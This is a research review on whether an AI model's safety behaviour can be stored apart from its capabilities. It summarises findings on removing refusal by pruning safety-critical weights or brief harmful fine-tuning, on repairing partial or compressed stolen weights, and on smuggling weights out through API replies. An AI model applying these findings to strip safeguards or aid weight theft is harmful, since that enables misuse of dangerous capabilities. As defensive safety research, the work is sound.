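# Can Safety-Critical Functions Be Physically Separated from General Capabilities in an AI Model?

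## What would be separated, and what a safe leak would mean

A large AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model does. Anyone with a full copy can run the model, alter it and share it without the developer's permission. One proposed remedy is to divide the model so that someone who obtains one part has something that is neither dangerous nor easy to complete. Developers can divide it by location, keeping some weights on one machine, in secure hardware or with one owner, and the rest elsewhere. They can also divide it by ability, if training can steer dangerous knowledge into weights that they can withhold.

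In both cases, the *remainder* is the part an adversary obtains, and the *held-back part* is the part that stays secret or unreleased. *Repair* is any training or reconstruction that restores the remainder's missing ability.

### Layers, weights and the stages of training

Most leading general-purpose models are transformers. These neural networks use an "attention" mechanism to pick out the most relevant parts of their input, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A transformer is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the top of the stack predicts the next word or word fragment. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. Layer i computes Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ), where Xᵢ stands for the activations it produces and θᵢ for its weights. The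 activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Since each layer's only input is the activations from the layer below, an engineer can cut the stack between any two layers and run the two pieces on different machines.

Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the text in an enormous collection piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a comparatively small dataset, such as medical notes or good answers to users' questions.

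Refusal behaviour, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, is added after pretraining, in a stage that costs less. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that researchers have found it hard to remove. If a model has learned how to make a toxin, refusal training changes its reply to people who ask but leaves the knowledge in place.

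Refusal is easy to remove because it is a thin addition to the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on relatively few examples can remove a model's safeguards and leave its capabilities intact. Some trace of the safety training may still survive. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model made compliant by harmful fine-tuning can still represent internally that a request is harmful. Recognising harm and declining to help therefore appear to be partly distinct.

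### Physical and functional separation

Separation is *physical* when different weights are stored or run in different places. Physical separation does not imply *functional* separation, in which different abilities depend on different weights, so that deleting one set removes one ability and leaves the others intact.

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case of physical separation. Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs the input through her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob finishes the computation, measures the error and works backwards through his layers to find how the weights should change. He then sends Alice the gradients she needs to adjust her layer. This is called split learning. Neither party can run the model alone, but the arrangement doesn't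 assign different subjects to Alice's and Bob's layers, and every question passes through both.

Withholding some of a model's layers also fails to keep its ability out of reach. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (2022) describes this problem in networks that sort inputs into categories. The activations of different categories already begin to separate in the lower layers, so a party who holds those layers can train a new top with a few labelled examples or look for clusters. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, divides a model into three blocks and gives the middle one to the owner of the data. The owner cannot reconstruct the full model, but the bottom and middle blocks together may still produce representations useful for related tasks, so *PrivaDE* has to consider how hard the missing bottom block would be to rebuild.

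Functional separation without physical separation protects nothing either. If all of a model's dangerous knowledge sat in one known group of weights, but the developer stored that group in the same file as the rest, a thief would take both. Proposals to train dangerous knowledge into removable modules need both kinds of separation. A developer also cannot assume that an ability is in a fixed place in the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to three models of eight or nine billion weights by three different methods, and the choice of method changed how the networks computed refusal.

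### Which leaks would be harmless

If the developer holds back the safety behaviour and the rest leaks, the thief gets a capable model that refuses nothing. This is the most dangerous kind of leak, because the model can be used as it is. Someone who stole an undivided model could get roughly the same result, but only after a little fine-tuning. Filters outside the model don't help, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the filters. The most literal reading of "separating safety-critical functions" therefore protects the wrong part. For a leak to be safe, the held-back part has to contain something that the dangerous ability needs.

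The opposite leak, of safety behaviour without capability, would be nearly harmless. A component that can only detect or decline harmful requests will not help anyone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and an adversary might study a leaked safety component in much the same way. But the adversary would still need access to a capable model to exploit any weaknesses they found.

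A remainder with general ability but without dangerous knowledge is the more interesting case, because the developer could publish it deliberately. Whether it is harmless depends on whether the knowledge is absent rather than just suppressed, and on what counts as dangerous. Many abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as a closely intertwined pair, and leave open whether filtering the training data could remove one without the other. A model with no knowledge of virology can still write a fraudulent email, so "harmless" here means harmless only in the fields the developer chose to remove.

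Research on pruning, which removes layers to make models faster, suggests that an incomplete set of layers may still work. The method in *SimDiff* (2026) retained over 91% of the performance of LLaMA2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, at a pruning ratio of 25%. Repairing a pruned model can help, even without further training. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models and replaced the missing layers with a fitted linear map, a much simpler operation. With this repair, the least damaging layers to remove formed one contiguous block. This should concern anyone planning a physical split, because a contiguous block is the most convenient part of a model to put on a separate machine.

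The pruning results are limited evidence about leaks. Pruning researchers look for the layers whose loss hurts the model least, while a defender would look for those whose loss hurts it most. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports that layers that seem redundant when a model merely predicts text may be critical for reasoning. So an incomplete stack may be useless or nearly intact, and the only way to find out is to test the particular layers that remain.

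### Two tests for a division

The first test is that the remainder must not be dangerous as it stands, compared with what the adversary could already get. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for how much releasing a model raises the risk beyond that from existing models and other technologies. They caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

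The second test concerns repair, which must cost a large share of what the adversary would otherwise spend. As a ratio:

cost of repair ÷ the lower of (cost of training from scratch, cost of bringing an open model to the same ability)

If the ratio is near zero, the adversary gets almost all of the model's value from the leak. If it is one or higher, the adversary would do as well without the remainder.

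*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for a scheme in which many participants train and serve a model together and none ever has a usable full set of weights. Its "excludability ratio" divides the compute an attacker needs to produce an equivalent model, including the compute used to take part, by the compute that trained the original. Long and colleagues tested an attacker who had collected every layer of a model with about a billion weights, but in versions that did not fit together. At first the assembled model predicted text about as badly as a network with random weights. Fine-tuning it to a chosen level of performance took at least 60% of the compute needed to reach that level by training from scratch. Such figures are upper bounds on the compute an attacker needs, because an untried method may be faster. Martic and colleagues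 made the same point about their earlier measure of how hard it is to complete a model with missing layers.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the other extreme. The researchers compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its size, which damaged it, and then repaired it with further training on a billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01% of the amount used in its original pretraining. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than chance, so almost all of the repaired model's ability came from the damaged copy. The result does not carry over directly to a divided model, because compression keeps an approximate version of every weight, whereas division removes some weights altogether.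 It does show how little training a repair can need when the remaining weights still hold most of the information.

A remainder can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the lower layers in split learning can't classify anything by themselves, but a few labelled examples are enough to turn them into a working classifier.

Open models complicate the second test. A *public base model* is an openly available model that the developer fine-tuned to make the private one, or that resembles it. It lowers the cost of the adversary's alternative, which raises the ratio. It may also lower the cost of repair, if the adversary can use its layers in place of the missing ones. A division that looks strong when compared with training from scratch may therefore be weak once the adversary has such a model. If the open model already has the dangerous ability, holding back part of the private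 model achieves little, however high the ratio.

Who can afford the repair also depends on its cost in dollars, not just its cost relative to training. If the training run cost $300 million, a repair at one per cent of that would cost $3 million, which is beyond most individuals but trivial for a state. An adversary who wants one dangerous skill may also stop well before restoring the whole model.

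### The adversary's resources

*Theft from a developer.* Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the risk is considerable. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that developers serve models from rented chips and shared data centres, where the weights stay unchanged through millions of requests, and that a competitor could reuse or fine-tune a stolen copy at negligible extra cost. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who has already broken into such a server and can read the unencrypted weights, but must smuggle them out over the network, hidden in ordinary replies to fake user accounts. They assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. A developer who splits a model between machines relies on the same assumption, which holds only if a partial copy is hard to repair. To attempt the repair, the thief has public text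 datasets and whatever compute a criminal group or a government can muster. If the developer sells access to the model, the thief can also query the intact version.

An adversary who can query a model can train another model to imitate its outputs without stealing the weights. This is called distillation, and Gekker and colleagues treat it as an unsolved problem even for a future device that would never let the weights out. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, IBTimes UK reported in *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).

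*Models on customers' machines.* A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside service might want the model on its own computers. The vendor can leave most layers exposed so the customer can fine-tune them, and keep a few in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor meant to be unreadable to the machine's owner. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an adversary who knows the whole model's architecture and the exposed weights, and who can submit queries and record both the final answers and the activations that leave the secured part. The adversary puts random weights in place of the secured layers and trains them on those records. The basic version of the attack used about 51,000 examples from public datasets. When the TEE held only the top of Llama2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the attack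 recovered nearly all of the model's functionality in six subject areas.

*Open release.* The developer deliberately publishes the remainder and cannot recall it. The adversary can be anyone, with any amount of compute and no deadline, and nobody monitors the attempts. Adversaries can query the held-back part only if the developer also runs the complete model as a service. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. They put open models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a remainder that is hard to repair today may have an open substitute within a year.

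*Shared ownership.* Several parties may want a model that runs only if all of them consent. For this setting, Martic and colleagues assume the strongest realistic adversary, who has everything except the missing weights, including the entire training dataset. Long and colleagues assume an adversary who has much less compute than the group as a whole but can leave and rejoin under new names, and who would eventually have held every block of layers over a long training run. Code and data may be public throughout. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme reduces safety in one respect, because if no one ever has the whole model, no one can inspect its weights or disable it.

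## Where safety behaviour sits in a model's weights

To store a model's safety behaviour separately from the rest of the model, a developer would first have to find the weights that produce it. Researchers usually search for these weights by disabling parts of the network and testing what the model can no longer do. They look for weights whose loss stops the model refusing harmful requests but does not affect its performance on ordinary tasks.

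### Early searches

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran such a search on the chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One of their two techniques scored individual weights. The other treated each grid of weights as a sum of simpler patterns, known as ranks, and scored those.

About 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks, mattered for safety but little for anything else. Without them, a model that had complied with none of the harmful test requests complied with more than 90%. Any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as compliance, so the figure may include some nonsense. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. That loss could be bigger than it looks, because guessing would score about 37%. But in one rank-level experiment, accuracy did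 not fall at all, and the model still complied with 71% of ordinary harmful requests.

The separation worked only because Wei and colleagues spared the weights that ordinary tasks also use. When they removed the top-scoring safety weights without this exception, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Evidently, many of the weights that matter most for refusing harmful requests are also needed to produce coherent text.

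### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) proposes a reason why so few weights might be enough. A model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so according to the hypothesis, safety training only has to teach the model whether to fulfil or refuse a request and give it a few stock refusals. This choice is a yes-or-no classification, which a small number of components could handle. Li and Kim concede that they can't prove the hypothesis directly because nobody can sample enough of a model's possible outputs, so they tested its prediction about the number of components instead.

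They used neurons and channels as their components, called them units, and sorted them into four groups. The table gives their results for the Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights. The last column is the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

| Units removed | Share of all units | Accuracy on ordinary tests | Harmful requests obeyed |
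|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 18% |
| Safety-critical (serve only safety) | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Utility-critical (serve only ordinary ability) | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Mixed (serve both) | 70.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Redundant (serve neither) | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |

The result was similar in the newer Llama-3-8B, where 1.4% of units were safety-critical. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 29% to 93%.

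The 1.3% figure is easy to overinterpret. The mixed group is more than fifty times as large, and Li and Kim write that safety relies on the small subset but is not "constructed by" it. The mixed group's size is also uncertain, because it consists of whatever was left after they identified the other three groups.

Li and Kim also compared the chat model with the pretrained model it was built from. Safety-critical units made up 1.3% of the chat model's units, and most of these (1.14 percentage points) had contributed to ordinary ability before the model's later training. That training had mostly repurposed existing units, and further training can repurpose them again. When Li and Kim fine-tuned the chat model on a general instruction dataset, more than half of its safety-critical units became mixed.

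If those units were the whole mechanism, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve refusal, but the evidence conflicts. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 ordinary examples, after which it obeyed 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the two-thirds of the weights that mattered most for safety only reduced this to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Li and Kim had more success. In one of their tests, fine-tuning raised the rate of highly harmful replies from 0.3% to 16.1%, but only to 7.2% when they froze the safety-critical units and some of the mixed ones. Their fine-tuning did far less damage even without freezing, which probably explains some of the difference. Freezing may slow the accidental loss of refusal without stopping an adversary who is determined to remove it.

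### Necessary for refusal, or containing it

These experiments identify weights that refusal depends on, but a developer who wants to put safety on a separate machine needs a part of the model that *contains* safety. A small made-up example shows the difference.

A model of 1,000 units in Li and Kim's proportions would have 706 mixed units and 13 safety-critical units. Some of the mixed units might compute a score for how harmful a request is, such as 0.9 for a request to make a toxin and 0.1 for a cake recipe. The 13 safety-critical units would multiply this score by 1 and pass it on, and the model would refuse whenever the result was above 0.5. Without the 13 units, the result would always be 0 and the model would answer every request. The 13 units would therefore be necessary for refusal.

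These 13 units cannot produce refusals by themselves, because they only pass on a harm score that other units compute. Without them, the other 987 units still score the toxin request at 0.9 and still contain the knowledge needed to make the toxin. To withhold everything that refusal might depend on, the developer would have to withhold the mixed units too, up to 719 of the 1,000, and the model would lose most of its general ability.

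Removal tests can also miss units that contribute to refusal. If a second set of 13 units passed on the same score, removing either set alone would leave the model refusing as before. Neither set would look necessary, although removing both would end refusal.

### Evidence that safety is spread out

If one part of a model did contain safety, searches that began with different harmful requests should arrive at the same part. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this for four published search methods, including the weight-scoring one from Wei and colleagues. They ran each method with ten sets of harmful requests and compared the ten regions it found:

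overlap = components in all ten regions ÷ components in at least one region

Most overlap scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72, where 1 would mean that all ten regions were identical. The scores dropped much further when the researchers removed the components that ordinary tasks also use. For one neuron-level method on Llama 2, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

This measure is strict because a component has to turn up in all ten searches to count as shared. The scores are also far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have an overlap of about 0.005. So the searches find something in common, but its boundary depends on the data. With the method from Wei and colleagues, sets of requests about similar kinds of harm tended to identify similar regions. A developer who searched with requests about cybercrime would hold back somewhat different weights from one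 who searched with requests about drugs. Li and colleagues leave open whether safety has no fixed region, has one with blurred edges, or has backup components that take over when others fail.

The rough depth of safety behaviour seems more stable than its exact location. In three models, *Tripwire* (2026) found safety neurons concentrated in the middle-to-upper layers and nearly absent from the early ones. Their concentration peaked around layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models and 15 to 21 in a Qwen model from Alibaba. Li and colleagues found that the layers where a model begins to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones were consistent across their ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the method's next step, which narrows these down to specific safety layers. A developer could put such a block of layers on a separate machine, but every ordinary request would still have to pass through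 it.

Training changes many weights at once, and the change can be pictured as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has its own directions in that space, even if no single weight is used only for safety. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

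The safety directions made both maths training and harmful training more effective than random directions did. Changes along the safety directions have a large effect on behaviour of any kind. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was maths, removing the safety directions from the resulting change in the weights lowered both harmfulness and maths ability. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for maths prompts.

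Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, in models of up to seven billion weights, so a more complicated separation could still exist. Their result is compatible with the small regions that Wei and colleagues found, because Wei's team looked for parts of the model whose removal breaks refusal, while Ponkshe's team looked for parts that hold only safety.

### Models built from separate experts

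Mixture-of-experts models look like better candidates for physical separation, because part of each layer is already divided into smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. If safety behaviour depended on a handful of experts, a developer could store those experts separately.

The best evidence that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few experts comes from *SAFEx* (2025). Disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-MoE lowered its refusal rate by 22%, which is a large effect for 0.2% of the experts but far from a total loss of refusal. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a defence that strengthens the experts most relevant to safety. It worked best when it covered 10 to 15% of the experts in each layer. If that share is a fair guide to how many experts are involved, safety behaviour is spread much more widely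 than the *SAFEx* result suggests.

Mixtral, an open model with 256 experts across 32 layers, shows still less specialisation. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) scored each expert by how often the router chose it and by how strongly its routing weights affected the model's predictions. On the first score, 216 experts showed no clear preference for harmless or harmful prompts, and on the second, 245 showed none. Suppressing five selected experts cut refusals from 24 to 14 in 100 harmful prompts in one experiment, and from 34 to 22 in another. However, the routing analysis used only ten prompts of each kind, and the unmodified model's refusals differed between the two experiments by about as much as suppression reduced them. Mixtral has far fewer experts than Qwen3-MoE, so each may have to serve more purposes.

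*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) compared the refusal signal in single experts with the signal in a whole layer, in Mixtral and two other models. The signal from the best single expert anywhere in the network gave 78% as much control over refusal as the whole-layer signal. The signal from the best expert at the place where the whole-layer signal worked best gave 54% as much. In two of the three models, knowing which experts the router favoured for harmful prompts did little to show where the signal was strong.

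Some of the refusal signal also bypasses the experts. Experts, both singly and in groups, accounted for less of the signal when the system prompt contained safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which every token passes through, handles refusals that depend on such instructions. If so, a developer who withheld the "safety experts" would still leave some of the safety behaviour in the model.

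### The safety gap

Researchers may disagree about where refusal sits, but removing it does not depend on finding it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous open models become without their safeguards. They used two definitions:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − the same with safeguards

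For biology, accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing. A single test with dangerous questions and expert answers would be more direct, but publishing one could be a security risk.

Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 family. The last two columns are the products of the published accuracy and compliance figures.

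| Model size (weights) | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

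Accuracy hardly changed, so the 51 examples changed which questions the models would answer but had little effect on their knowledge. The gap roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception because it already answered 18% of the dangerous questions, which left less refusal to remove.

Knowledge explains only part of the growth. Larger Llama models also became more compliant after the fine-tuning. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap widened partly because larger models refused more often to begin with. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had almost no safeguard to lose, since it answered 74% of the dangerous biology questions before any tampering.

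Even fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples, many of them explicit refusals, raised the largest Llama model's compliance from 0.03 to 0.60.

The product is a rough measure, because a model that guessed at every multiple-choice question and refused nothing would still score about 0.25. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples also made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, though less so in larger models. The quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the smallest Llama model but only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the largest. None of the models had training designed to make safeguards hard to remove. In a companion article, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues note that they tried only two ways of removing safeguards and that other datasets might give different results.

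### What the held-back part has to carry

Whether safety is concentrated in a few units or spread through the network matters little to a developer planning a split. If losing 1.3% of the units is enough to break refusal, locking those units away leaves a thief with a working model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. If safety is spread through the network, the developer can withhold it only by withholding much of the model's ability too, and that missing ability is what would make the leak safe.

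Either way, the held-back part has to carry capability, and the utility-critical units come closer to doing that. When Li and Kim removed them from Llama 2, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.5 to 180. But they measured this immediately after the removal, without trying to repair the model. The remainder would also be useless to legitimate users, because those units serve general ability. If the developer wants to publish the remainder, the held-back units should carry dangerous knowledge and little else, and none of the four groups isolates that knowledge.

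Wei and colleagues suggest instead building safety into the weights that ability needs, which is also the aim of some tamper-resistant training. Li and Kim's work, however, hints that trainers can partly control where in a model a behaviour is learned. They taught an older Llama model to follow instructions while changing only the 20% of its units they had judged redundant, and it did about as well on most tests as when they changed every unit. Following instructions is a much broader skill than knowing how to culture a pathogen, so the experiment doesn't show whether trainers could place dangerous knowledge in the same way.

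## Rebuilding a missing part by retraining

If the held-back part carries some of the model's ability, an adversary can train a replacement for it. Martic and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much training this takes when several owners share a model that should run only with everyone's consent. Cryptography can already enforce such consent. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation splits each number among several parties so that no single share reveals anything. But by the estimates available in 2018, each multiplication took more than 1,000 times the computing resources with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times with secure multiparty computation, which ruled both out for training large networks. Splitting the layers between the parties adds very little computation, but its security is limited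 by how hard the missing layers are to retrain.

### The model completion problem

Martic and colleagues asked how much training an adversary who lacks only the missing weights would need to recover the original performance, and named this the *model completion problem*. They defined its hardness as follows, where the adversary uses whichever retraining procedure is fastest:

hardness(α) = expected value of (steps to retrain to level α ÷ steps the original training took to reach level α)

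The level α sets how much of the original performance the adversary wants back. It works through the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss at level α = α × (best loss of the trained model) + (1 − α) × (loss of the untrained model)

An image classifier might be wrong 100% of the time before training and 40% of the time afterwards. Full recovery (α = 1) then means returning to a 40% error rate, 90% recovery means 46%, and 50% recovery means 70%.

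A hardness of 0.1 at the 90% level means the adversary needs a tenth of the steps the original run took to reach 46% errors, which is less than a tenth of the whole run. Because the denominator changes with the level, partial recovery can have a higher hardness than full recovery. Hardness can't exceed 1, because the adversary can always discard the leaked weights and train from scratch.

The researchers filled the gap with random weights and tried four retraining procedures:

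1. Retrain the whole network, including the leaked weights.
2. Freeze the leaked weights and train only the replacement.
3. Make the replacement larger than the original part, since networks with spare weights often learn faster.
4. Draw the random starting weights from a different distribution.

The first of the four procedures usually worked best, but an untried one could be faster, so the measured values are only upper bounds. A hardness of 0.4 shows that an adversary needs *at most* 40% of the original training, while the developer wants to know the minimum an adversary would need. An adversary who can observe the missing part's outputs may also have a faster method than any of these four.

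### Results for image and game-playing networks

Martic and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet50, and three agents that learned to play video games by reinforcement learning (trial and error). In each experiment they erased one part of a trained network, usually a single layer, and retrained. The table gives the range across the erased parts, using the median result from the faster of the first two procedures.

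| Network | Full recovery | 80% recovery | 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C (Atari games) | 0.11–0.66 | 0.05–0.57 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow (Atari games), stored experience kept | 0.39–0.52 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.25–0.34 |
| Rainbow, stored experience erased | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.49–0.58 |
| IMPALA (3D games) | 0.39–0.51 | not reported | 0.28–0.62 |

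In many settings, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original model. Partial recovery took far less for the image classifiers, but not for IMPALA.

How hard a missing layer was to replace depended more on its location and type than on its size. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, and its large fully connected layer has about 1.18 million, or 93% of the network. Yet the first layer was twice as hard to replace, with a hardness of 0.66 compared with 0.33. Erasing the first layer makes the inputs to every later layer wrong. The researchers also found no significant difference in hardness between a small AlexNet with 7.5 million weights and a large one with 54.7 million.

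ResNet50 was the easiest to repair partially, probably because of its skip connections. These carry activations past a group of layers, so each group adds to its input instead of replacing it. If one group is missing, much of the signal still gets through. Transformers also have skip connections, which is a problem for anyone who wants to split a language model, because a missing part may be easier to rebuild.

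The game-playing agents were generally harder to complete because they produce their own training data. An agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to rediscover the situations it needs to learn from. Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves, and when the adversary had this record, hardness fell from about 0.7 to between 0.39 and 0.52. Language model pretraining is closer to the image case, since the text exists whether or not the model works.

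The 40% figure may reflect the retraining schedule more than the networks. For 90% recovery of AlexNet, hardness was 0.5 for every layer in every run. In the original training, Martic and colleagues first cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, after 60,000 batches of images. In retraining they cut it after 30,000, half as many. Networks often improve sharply after such a cut, so the 0.5 probably reflects its timing. ResNet50 has a similar pattern at full recovery. The cut came a third of the way through retraining, and hardness was 0.34 to 0.36 for every part. An earlier cut might have given a lower figure.

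A more recent paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), shows that a fixed learning rate can make a model seem harder to repair than it is. The researchers scaled down part of a small text classifier before release, which shrank the gradients used to repair it. At the most extreme setting, the squared size of the gradients fell by a factor of ten billion. Raising the learning rate to compensate restored the ordinary course of recovery, so the apparent barrier came entirely from the attacker's choice of learning rate.

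### Deleting layers from language models

Language models can lose a single layer with little harm. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), researchers replaced each of the 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer, with random weights and then fine-tuned the model on three language tasks. Replacing a layer had little effect, except for the first layer on one task. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports similar results without fine-tuning for a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B. Deleting any one of 21 of the 31 tested layers raised perplexity by less than 0.5.

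*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of deleting single layers from SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million weights. The results ranged from a slight improvement to a perplexity more than 600 times as high. Deleting layer 12 raised perplexity by 6%, while deleting layer 10 made it about 100 times as high. A developer would want to hold back layers like layer 10, but these figures measure the damage before any retraining, so they don't show how much training it would take to repair the model.

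Some repairs are quick. In *No Free Swap* (2026), training only a small set of added weights for 200 steps undid 48 to 60% of the perplexity increase caused by deleting layers from Qwen3-8B. The adversary can also start from something better than random weights. *All is Not Lost* (2025) studies how to recover a block of layers lost when computers fail during training. In a model with 500 million weights, filling the gap with a copy of a neighbouring block worked much better than using random weights, and averaging the neighbouring blocks worked better still. None of the four procedures from 2018 used neighbouring layers in this way.

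Further progress costs more and more. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, removed roughly 15 to 35% of six models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, and retrained them on up to a billion tokens of public text. Their formula for the remaining damage is:

L − L₀ = (1/ρ)^γ × (1/N₀)^δ × (N_C/N₀^α + D_C/D^β + E)

Here L is the loss after retraining, L₀ the loss before pruning, ρ the share of weights removed, N₀ the original number of weights and D the number of retraining tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results, and this α is unrelated to the recovery level above. Only D_C/D^β shrinks as the adversary retrains on more tokens. If β were 0.3, halving it would take about ten times as many tokens. The adversary therefore needs relatively few tokens for the first part of the recovery and most of them for the last part.

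Most pruning studies don't compare retraining with training from scratch, so they provide little evidence about hardness. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Small LLMs*. They pretrained a model with eight billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it in various ways and retrained what was left on 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same reduced shape from random weights. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests for two kinds of removal.

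| Removed | Retrained on 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 32 layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Half the individual weights, chosen by the Wanda method | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

For the model that lost half its layers, the hardness at 64.4% is roughly between 0.2 and 1, because a network trained from scratch would need between 50 and 250 billion tokens to reach that level. For the model that lost half its individual weights, the hardness is roughly below 0.2, because a network trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens still fell short of the repaired model. Martic and colleagues had predicted this difference, since they expected a network that had lost some weights in every layer to be easier to repair than one that had lost a whole layer.

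The more layers Xu and colleagues removed, the less useful the remaining layers were for retraining. When only 2 of the 32 layers remained, retraining did about as well as starting from random weights. A hardness close to 1 is therefore possible, but here almost the entire stack was held back. Long and colleagues measured 60% when the adversary had every layer, but that result depended on secret transformations that made the layers incompatible.

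Pruning researchers remove the least important parts of a model and usually don't replace them, because they want a smaller model. An adversary could insert new layers in place of a missing part and train those.

### Abilities that return slowly

Average scores can hide large losses. *ShortGPT* (2024) removed 27% of Llama2-7B, put small replacement modules in the gaps and retrained the model. Removal lowered the average score over 13 tests from 47.8 to 41.2, and retraining raised it to 43.2, about 90% of the original. But on a summarisation test, the score fell from 19.4 to 0.7 and recovered only to 4.9.

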